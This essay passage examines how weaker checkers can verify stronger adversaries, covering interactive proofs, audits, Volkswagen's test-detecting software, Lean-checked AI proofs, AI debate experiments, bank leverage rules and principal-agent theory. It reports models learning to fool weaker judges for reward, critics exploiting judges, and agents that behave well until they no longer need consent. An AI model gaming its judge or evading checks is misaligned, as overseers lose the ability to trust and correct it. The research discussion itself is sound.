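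An *interactive proof* lets a weak checker, called the verifier, test such a claim by questioning the party that makes it, called the prover. The prover may be dishonest and has unlimited computing power. For the wiring diagrams, each round goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams.
2. The verifier renumbers its terminals at random and shows the prover the result.
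3. The prover has to say which diagram the verifier started from.

If the circuits really are different, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered diagram could equally well have come from either original. The prover can then only guess, and no amount of intelligence improves the guess. A lying prover survives one round with probability 1/2, and survives *k* rounds with probability

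(1/2)^k

The chance of guessing the coin correctly in every round is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and less than one in a million after 20. The prover is far more intelligent than the verifier but can't see the coin, and this small difference in information is enough for the verifier to succeed.

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that two sets of yes-or-no questions, called IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). IP contains the questions whose answers a verifier with limited time can check by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long it took. ("Limited" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) These sets include questions about who can force a win in many board games of limited length, so a poor player with an ordinary computer could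 check a perfect player's claim that White can always win within a set number of moves.

The general method turns the question into a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values, which are far too many for the verifier to add up. The prover supports the claim with a simpler polynomial, and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is 10 and the verifier picks from a billion numbers, a false polynomial has the right value at the chosen point with a probability of at most one in 100 million. Otherwise, the prover must defend another false claim, about a smaller sum. This continues until only one value remains, which the verifier can calculate alone.

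Interactive proofs are a counterexample, at least in principle, to the claim that checks need cognitive parity, because they let a verifier with limited computing power check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power. But the two sides must first agree on a question in exact mathematical form, and few disputes between firms and regulators involve such a question.

### Accounts, surprise counts and road tests

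Institutions use looser versions of the same idea. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in two accounts and the totals must agree. A cashier who steals €500 and reduces the cash account to hide it must also invent a matching expense. False entries that match still balance, so an auditor has to compare the books with records that the cashier doesn't control, such as the bank's. The officials who examined Madoff instead got his trading records from Madoff himself.

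Surprise counts use randomness more directly. Suppose a company claims to have 200 full warehouses, but 40 are empty. An auditor who visits ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. The company's intelligence doesn't change that chance unless it can predict the auditor's choice or tamper with what the auditor sees. Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, an American company at the centre of a 1963 scandal, deceived inspectors by filling storage tanks mostly with water, floating some oil on top, and pumping oil from tank to tank ahead of them.

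Cross-examination resembles the polynomial method, because each false answer commits the witness to others until the lawyer reaches one that the court can check. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders falsely accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was. They give different answers because they had agreed on a story without foreseeing this question. Two copies of one AI system might give the same false answer even when questioned separately.

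Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests because regulators used a fixed laboratory driving cycle that the company could predict. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

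The researchers weren't looking for fraud, and they never had to read the engine's software. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, once it was clear that regulators would not approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation.

All these checks need a precise question, evidence that the adversary can't alter, and some element that it can't predict.

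| Check | Precise question | Evidence out of the adversary's reach | What it must not predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-entry accounts | Do the books agree with each other and with the bank? | The bank's records | Which entries the auditor will trace |
| Surprise count | How many warehouses are full? | The goods present when the auditor arrives | Where and when the auditor will come |
| Cross-examination | Which tree was it? | The other witness's separate answer | The question |
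| Road test | How much nitrogen oxide does the car emit? | The exhaust gas | When someone is measuring |

Greater intelligence can't change how much gas leaves an exhaust pipe, but it could help an adversary recognise a test or tamper with evidence that the checker believes is safe. Better software might have detected the portable instruments, perhaps from their weight.

### Proofs that nobody understands

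In mathematics, people now routinely check work they could not have produced. AI systems have written many of their recent proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps.

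Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes an extreme example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checking programs accepted the proof, but nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, says he has no understanding of the proof but is "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof I have ever encountered".

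Cognitive parity requires checkers to be able to follow what the other party does. Sutherland can't follow this argument, but the check still works because a small, well-tested program verifies it one step at a time.

People using a proof checker must still decide whether the formal statement is the one that matters. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because the computer would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

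Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read comfortably. An AI system built by the company Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The Riemann proof is safer in this respect because Lean's shared library contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof.

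Two results from December 2026 show that what a proof check establishes depends on the exact statement checked. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the theorem that at least one such space exists. The accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem doesn't cover.

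The other result, from an internal Claude model, answers the invariant subspace problem, the question in operator theory of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the proof through three independent checking programs. The auditors also traced every definition to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not just the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples.

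A formal proof also does not necessarily verify the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change its meaning until the computer accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to its written proof. The formal theorem still holds, but Lean has not checked the steps in the written proof.

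In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once and withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had come with Lean code. Of the 290 results that did, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that this code did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

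Human checkers are also running short of time. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. Authors may now submit at most five papers each, and must record a video explaining each one. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video is a weaker test of understanding than an oral examination, because authors know in advance what they have to explain and can rehearse it.

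### Weak judges and strong debaters

Most disputes can't be written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In 2018, AI researchers proposed a method called *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3 per cent before reading a debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8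 per cent, which was not a significant change. Having an opponent therefore seems to matter, though more than four in ten judges were still wrong after a debate.

When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves afterwards added nothing. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

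In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of equal ability agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The gains below are relative to letting the solver argue for its answer unopposed, in points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally.

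| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |

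A wide gap in problem-solving ability didn't prevent debate from working. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight logic problems by itself, yet it judged much better with a critic's help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge tested the critic's points instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic might supply an input on which a program fails, and the judge can check that without being able to write the program. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to rely on the critic's word. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially as the widest gaps were all on the logic problems.

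In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured capability gaps in Elo points, the scale used for chess. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, ability made little difference to either side. Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points, allowing for a chain in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. For debate, the chance was 51.7 per cent, and lower when the overseen systems were stronger. In chess, the weaker player's expected score at that gap is about 9 per cent. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since one measures general ability and the other skill at a single game, but debate seems to give the weaker side better odds than chess does. Even so, a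 regulator would hardly accept oversight that fails about half the time.

The debaters in these three studies had not practised against their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker, unchanging judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when training used the true answers.

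The model fooled a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated. The critics also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, they wrote long objections and won almost every case. Limiting them to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will probably teach them to fool the judge unless designers restrict them in a similar way.

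### Is this business plan harmless?

All four debate studies used questions with known answers so that the researchers could count the judges' mistakes. Many questions that regulators care about have no known answer. Suppose an AI system advises a company to buy 40 small haulage firms over three years, and someone has to decide whether the plan is harmless. Each purchase is legal and profitable, but together they would give the company control of a region's medicine deliveries.

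The question isn't precise, because people disagree about what counts as harm, whose harm matters and over what period. Writing it in Lean would require a definition of harm, and a proof would be only as useful as that definition. Most of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and the system that wrote the plan may also have written the forecasts. The checker can ask unexpected questions, but it can't test an answer about what will happen in five years the way it can test exhaust gas. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to questions that a program can't check.

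Verification asymmetry helps more in showing that a plan is harmful than in showing that it is harmless. A critic who notices the medicine problem can explain it in a paragraph, and a judge can check that explanation against a list of who delivers to which hospital. If no critic finds a problem, the plan may have none, or the critics may have missed one that was too subtle for them. With the wiring diagrams, random questions could establish that no matching existed, but only because "matching" had an exact definition.

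Checkers can break the broad question into narrower ones, such as whether the company would carry more than half of any region's medicines, and can answer many of these reliably. But whoever writes the questions has to foresee how a plan could do harm, and a far more capable planner might find a way that none of the questions covers.

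## Fixed rules, deposits and incentives that do not require understanding

A landlord who takes two months' rent as a deposit doesn't need to know how the tenant plans to treat the flat. If the tenant wrecks the kitchen, the landlord keeps the money. Checkers who can't judge an adversary's plans can often use similar devices, which either limit what the adversary may do or penalize it for bad outcomes. If these devices work, the checker doesn't need to understand the adversary's plan, so the adversary gains nothing by making it too clever to follow.

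### A cap on borrowing

A *bright-line limit*, such as a speed limit, is a rule whose breach is easy to see. Bank regulators have tried both bright lines and complicated rules for the same purpose. The *leverage ratio* divides a bank's capital by its total assets, so a minimum of 3 per cent lets a bank fund at most 97 per cent of its assets with other people's money. The risk-weighted rules in the Basel agreements instead give safe assets less weight than risky ones.

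Suppose a bank has €600 million in government bonds (risk weight zero), €300 million in mortgages (50 per cent) and €100 million in company loans (100 per cent). Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 150 + 100 = €250 million, so a capital requirement of 8 per cent comes to €20 million. A leverage ratio of 3 per cent, which applies to total assets, requires €30 million. The bank then sells its bonds and lends the money to companies. Later, the supervisor lets the bank use its own risk models, which give company loans a weight of 20 per cent.

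| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets | Capital at 3% of total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly government bonds | €250m | €20m | €30m |
| Bonds replaced by company loans | €850m | €68m | €30m |
| Same loans, bank's own weights | €290m | €23.2m | €30m |

When a bank switches to riskier assets, a risk-weighted rule requires it to hold more capital, but a leverage ratio does not. The risk-weighted rule works only until the bank can influence the weights, which is how German banks came to underreport their risks. The leverage ratio is then the stricter rule, and the supervisor can enforce it without understanding the bank's models.

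Even a crude rule needs someone to decide what counts as an asset. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) reports that US regulators worried in the 1980s that banks were moving assets off their balance sheets to improve their ratios. The current US ratio for the largest banks therefore includes many off-balance-sheet commitments.

### The dog and the frisbee

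The best-known case for simple rules in finance is *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators facing the uncertainty of a financial crisis should also use rules of thumb. Regulation had instead become more complex, with the Basel agreements growing from 30 pages in the first to 616 in the third. A large bank's models could contain several million parameters, estimated from a few decades of data at most, which left enormous scope for arbitrage.

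They tested the two kinds of ratio on about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors'. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a highly significant difference.

Part of the explanation is statistical and would hold even if every bank were honest. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, break down the error of a prediction like this:

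prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A simple rule leaves out relevant information, which adds bias, but a complex model has to estimate many numbers, and with little data those estimates vary a lot between samples. When Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators to samples of 100 US banks, it predicted failures among other banks worse than any single indicator. It also did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Even with samples of 1,000 banks, a single measure of liquidity predicted failures better than the model.

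The main objection is that a crude rule invites banks to take risks it doesn't measure. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained in 1987 that a US borrowing cap introduced in 1981 had encouraged some banks to cut back on safe assets, and regulators soon moved to risk weights. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged the problem. Their result reversed among some 8,500 mostly small US banks that already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, where only the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among 76 large banks. The leverage ratio was the best single predictor overall, but the risk-weighted ratio did better in North America, where regulators had already limited leverage. Both results fit Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but they could also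 reflect other differences between regions. The three studies are not fully independent evidence, because the economist Sujit Kapadia worked on the research behind all of them and their samples of large banks overlap.

Choi and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They compared 15 large US banks subject to a new minimum leverage ratio, finalised in 2014, with the 18 next largest, which were exempt. The yields on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to those of the exempt banks, and the covered banks seem to have bought riskier securities as well as shedding safe ones. Their loans did not become riskier. Their overall risk of default did not clearly rise, apparently because the most constrained banks also raised their capital ratios, but it did not clearly fall either. A study of European banks by Grill, Lang and Smith, *The Leverage Ratio, Risk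 Taking and Bank Stability*, reaches a more favourable conclusion, that such a rule leads banks to take slightly more risk but the extra capital more than makes up for it.

US regulators have since loosened the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) says that the leverage ratio should be a backstop for the largest banks and shouldn't discourage low-risk business, such as dealing in government bonds. The change took effect in April 2026. Six months later, according to Campbell's *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds. If so, the old limit had been discouraging banks from holding some of the safest assets they can own.

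Several crude rules together may work better than one. Buckmann and colleagues found that combining the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding gave the fewest false alarms for a regulator who wants to catch 85 per cent of the banks that will fail. A bank can get around the leverage ratio by buying riskier assets, but that raises its requirement under the risk-weighted rule. Haldane and Madouros still wanted able supervisors, but fewer of them and with much more experience, who would use their own judgement where the rulebook had become shorter.

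### Paying for the outcome

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm pays for it, no matter how careful they were. Suppose a chemical company uses an old process with a 1 per cent chance each year of a spill that does €500 million of damage. A process that never spills would cost an extra €2 million a year. The old process causes expected damage of €5 million a year, so a company that has to pay for spills will switch. The court needs to know only that a spill happened, where it came from and what it cost. Under a negligence rule, the court would also have to decide whether a careful company would have switched, which would require understanding the chemistry.

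The company's superior knowledge is useful here. If its engineers find a cheaper way to prevent spills, they will use it, and nobody outside the company has to know it exists.

The incentive fails if the company can't pay. If the company has only €100 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, so the old process costs it an expected €1 million a year, less than the €2 million it costs to switch. A deposit guarantees that the money is there, but it would have to exceed €200 million to change the company's decision, and the company doesn't have that much. The law could require it to buy insurance instead, but the insurer would want to know how likely a spill is, so somebody would still have to understand the chemistry.

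Delay has a similar effect. If the damage appears 30 years after the spill and the company discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, a bill of €500 million counts as about €116 million today. The expected cost of the old process falls to about €1.2 million a year, so the company keeps using that process. By the time the damage appears, the company may also have closed, or collected its deposit and left.

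Harm can also be hard to trace. If five factories discharge into the same river, each can blame the other four. The company in the example will switch only if it expects at least a 40 per cent chance that a court will trace the spill to it. The same deterrence condition applies to fraud, and a capable adversary can lower the chance of being caught in the same way.

Collateral works like a deposit, except that the borrower usually keeps using the asset. A bank that lends against a house can ignore the borrower's business plan because it can sell the house if the payments stop. But the bank must still value the house correctly, and a borrower who knows about a crack in the foundations has an advantage.

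A deposit also stops being simple when the parties dispute whether the condition for returning it has been met. India's securities regulator made Jane Street deposit about $500 million, but who keeps the money depends on whether the firm manipulated an index, which nobody can check by looking, as a landlord can check for a broken window. Liability and deposits therefore restrain a far cleverer party only when preventing harm is cheaper for it than delaying the harm, hiding its source or making it too large to pay for.

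### Looking at random

A tax authority that audits the 5 per cent of returns that look most suspicious will catch careless cheats, but someone who works out what makes a return look suspicious can avoid an audit almost entirely. If the authority instead chooses 5 per cent of returns by lottery each year, a clever cheat's return is as likely to be audited as anyone else's. Someone who cheats every year for 20 years then has about a 64 per cent chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.95^20).

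Random audits, like surprise counts of warehouses, work only if nobody can predict which returns will be chosen, and inspectors who try to pick at random tend to fall into habits. An authority can also use most of its audits on suspicious returns and assign the rest by lottery, so that nobody's risk of an audit falls to zero.

A lottery can replace insight in choosing whom to audit, but the auditor still has to recognise what the records show. If an audit exposes only one in ten of the most elaborate schemes, a 5 per cent chance of an audit means a 0.5 per cent chance of punishment, and only a penalty of more than 200 times the gain would deter such a scheme.

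Banks' accounts are easier to check at random because the deception often depends on timing. A bank that knows when it must report can borrow cash for that day and look healthier than it is. Haldane and Madouros recount that from 1869, US national banks had to report on surprise dates to prevent this. The reports became known as "call reports".

The Federal Reserve has recently made its annual stress test of large banks more predictable. The test estimates how much the banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the results affect how much capital they need. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek public comments every year on the test's scenarios and models, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). When the board proposed the changes, Governor Michael Barr objected that restrictions on the scenarios would make the test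 easier to game and less able to probe unusual risks (Federal Reserve statement, 2025). He had warned in an earlier Federal Reserve statement (2025) that banks would complain about models that demanded too much capital and keep quiet about those that demanded too little. A Federal Reserve statement supporting the changes (2025) said that openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and that public comments would improve the test.

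Both sides have a point. A bank can't correct a mistake in a model it has never seen, but a regulator can publish its models without revealing which scenario it will use. It could publish a hundred scenarios and pick one at random after the banks had reported their assets. A bank that prepared for all hundred would be close to managing its risk properly.

### An auction that rewards honesty

Economists who work on *mechanism design* write the rules of a game so that selfish players do what the designer wants. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

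Suppose a painting is worth €900 to Ana, €700 to Ben and €400 to Chloe, and the seller knows none of these figures. If all three bid what the painting is worth to them, Ana wins, pays Ben's bid of €700 and gains €200. She would get the same result by bidding €750, because her own bid doesn't set her price. If she bid €650, she would lose the painting and the €200 gain. If Ben bids €1,000 to win, he pays Ana's bid of €900 for a painting worth only €700 to him.

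In this auction, bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others bid. Let *v* be the painting's value to a bidder and *p* the highest rival bid. The bidder wants to win at price *p* if *p* is below *v* and to lose if *p* is above *v*, and a bid of *v* achieves the right result in either case. No strategy does better, so a child who bids *v* does as well as a genius with the same *v* against the same rivals. When everyone bids this way, the seller finds the person who values the painting most without having to know anyone's value beforehand.

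The proof assumes that the bidders act separately. The rule stops a single bidder from gaining by cleverness, but it also makes collusion more stable than in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids. If Ana pays Ben to stay away, she wins at Chloe's €400 and they have an extra €300 to share. Ben has no reason to break the agreement, because he would still have to pay €900 to win. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, Ana would bid just over €400 to profit from the deal, and Ben could cheat her by bidding €450.

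It also assumes that bidding is all anyone can do. Ana might bribe the auctioneer to lose Ben's bid, or read the bids before the auction closes. The seller could cheat too, by adding a false bid of €890 to raise Ana's price. And each bidder has to know what the painting is worth to them. If they all plan to resell it, its value depends on facts that some may know better than others, so expertise becomes an advantage again.

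Rewards for informants are mechanisms in the same sense, since the regulator sets the terms and people with better information decide whether to come forward. In each case the designer has to foresee the moves that matter and prevent or punish the rest. A far more capable player gains nothing from its intelligence inside a well-designed game, so it has more reason to look for moves outside the game.

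### Do smarter agents take more?

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as the owner of a company, hires an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ and whose actions the principal can't fully observe. Because the principal can't see everything the agent does, the agent can often earn more than it would take to get them to accept the job. Economists call this extra an *agency rent*.

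The economist Robin Hanson used this literature in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to answer the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while humans gradually lose control. Hanson took this to mean that more capable agents would extract so much more rent that people would end up worse off. He replied that economists hadn't found that smarter agents cause bigger problems, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and the rents in those models are still modest.

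A small model shows why. A project earns its owner €200,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of €10,000, and the owner can see only whether the project succeeded. The owner offers a bonus *b* for success. The manager works hard if

0.8*b* − 10,000 ≥ 0.5*b*

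which requires a bonus of at least €33,333. The manager then expects €26,667 for €10,000 worth of effort, so the rent is €16,667. The owner expects to keep €133,333, compared with €100,000 from paying no bonus and getting no effort. Nothing in the calculation depends on how intelligent the manager is, because the model's manager already makes the best possible choice.

But the manager has only two options, and the owner knows both. Suppose a cleverer manager finds a way to fake success that costs €5,000. The manager would collect the whole bonus and keep €28,333, which is more than honest work pays. The owner could demand better evidence if they knew about this, but otherwise they will pay a bonus for nothing. The manager might also find a way to empty the company's bank account, and that loss would not depend on the size of the bonus. In these models, perfect rationality means choosing well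 from a known list of options. In the real world, a more intelligent agent can also find more options, which most of the models leave out. Very few of them include a principal who reasons less well than the agent.

Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, choosing people to manage their wealth or kingdom, and doubts that more capable managers would leave the child worse off. He is probably right about a child with money in a country with working courts. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him and govern on his behalf, took the throne within three months, and no court could stop him. The case shows how much Hanson's example depends on someone being able to enforce the arrangement. It doesn't show that a gap in ability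 was to blame, since adult kings also lost their thrones to ambitious relatives.

Hanson's defenders can answer that people will stop using agents they can't hold to a contract. That would limit the damage if the failures are small at first and people notice them, but it wouldn't help against an agent that behaves well until it no longer needs the principal's consent. The models also don't cover what agents do with their rents. Hanson accepts that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually own most capital, but he treats this as a separate worry from Christiano's.

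The phrase "all else equal" also matters to his argument. He lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden information and actions, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can coordinate easily. A more capable agent would probably be better at hiding what it does and harder to replace. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems in which a supervising agent gives tasks to agents that have information it lacks. The paper treats this as harmless while the agents' aims match the supervisor's, but not if they acquire goals of their own and are willing to deceive. So intelligence could increase rents through conditions that economists already recognise, without being a separate cause.

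Hanson puts the burden of argument on those who think AI agents are radically different. This is reasonable for agents that have familiar options and work under enforceable contracts. But principal-agent models provide little evidence for either side about an agent that can find options its principal has never thought of, because they assume there are no such options.

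## Institutions as collective intelligence against a single adversary

Auditors, courts, expert witnesses, journalists and rival firms may all examine a clever new way of avoiding tax, and one of them may recognize a move that surprises another. So perhaps no individual checker has to match the adversary as long as the group can, like Hobbes's weak people who join forces against a strong one. How much this helps against a superhuman system depends on how much ability people gain by working together, which varies widely between tasks.

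### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Suppose investigators have to read five million emails at a minute each. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years, but 500 people could finish in about a month. None of them has to be especially clever, because they can read most of the emails in any order.

Other problems can't be split up like this. A chess player who wants to look 20 moves ahead can't give the last ten to a colleague, because nobody knows what position those moves start from until someone has worked out the first ten.

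Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on this distinction in Arbital's comparison of corporations with superintelligences. Boeing can design a much better passenger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that needed to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

Legal checks involve some work that divides well, such as searching records, and some that is more like Go, such as working out what an adversary will do next and how to respond. For detection, one success may also be enough. If 50 people each have an independent 3 per cent chance of noticing a fraud, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 per cent. More people can't make up for every gap in ability, though. If the adversary is clever enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the combined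 chance falls to about 5 per cent. Somebody with authority also has to believe the person who notices, as the Madoff case showed.

### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, widely regarded as the world chess champion, began an internet game against the World Team, which anyone could join. Microsoft hosted the game and gave each side about a day per move. Four strong teenage players studied the position and published their recommendations, other people argued about them on a forum, and the World Team played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part. Many were weak players, and on one move 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves.

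Voting alone probably wouldn't have got them far. Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996. The 1999 team was much better organised, largely thanks to Irina Krush, one of its four advisers, who was 15. She collected ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each, so anyone could see which ideas had already been refuted. On move 10 she proposed a move that nobody had played in a recorded game. From then until move 50 the team followed her every time, even when the other three advisers disagreed.

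Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put as much effort into a game, and for much of it he couldn't tell who was winning. He also read the World Team's forum, so he knew what his opponents were planning. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after move 50 but lost the draw on move 54, when it again followed Krush. The other three advisers had recommended moves that would have held the draw. Trusting one coordinator had made the team strong, but it also led the team to follow her mistake.

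Nielsen concludes in *Kasparov versus the World* that good coordination made the World Team stronger than any of its members. A chess player who commented on the essay gave most of the credit to Krush and a few grandmasters, and thought the crowd helped mainly by following them. He estimated that Kasparov was rated 300 to 400 points above Krush, so she could expect to score about 12 points in 100 ordinary games against him. He also argued that the slow pace helped the World, because he had trouble beating much weaker players by email.

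On either view, organisation and time seem to have added perhaps a few hundred rating points to the World Team's strength. That is a big difference between human players, but it only brought the team to about the level of the best individual. The best chess program of 2020 was rated 676 points above the human record, so it would probably have beaten the team easily.

A later crowd, with five coaches, did better, holding the world's top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, to a draw in 2025 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). It nearly lost a piece on the fifth move, when 35 per cent of voters chose a blunder and a better move won by just 700 votes. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, recalls that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 but drew with another in 2002, when he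 was 11. Counting the Karpov and Kasparov games, the crowds lost four times, drew twice and never won.

A draw was a good result for these crowds, but an institution checking an adversary sometimes has to win. When the state has to prove guilt, an undecided case lets the adversary go free. In Long-Term Capital, the taxpayer had the burden of proof, so an undecided case would have favored the government.

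### When a majority is wrong

Courts and committees often decide by voting, as the World Team did. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this makes a group more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of *n* judges picks the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

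P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2

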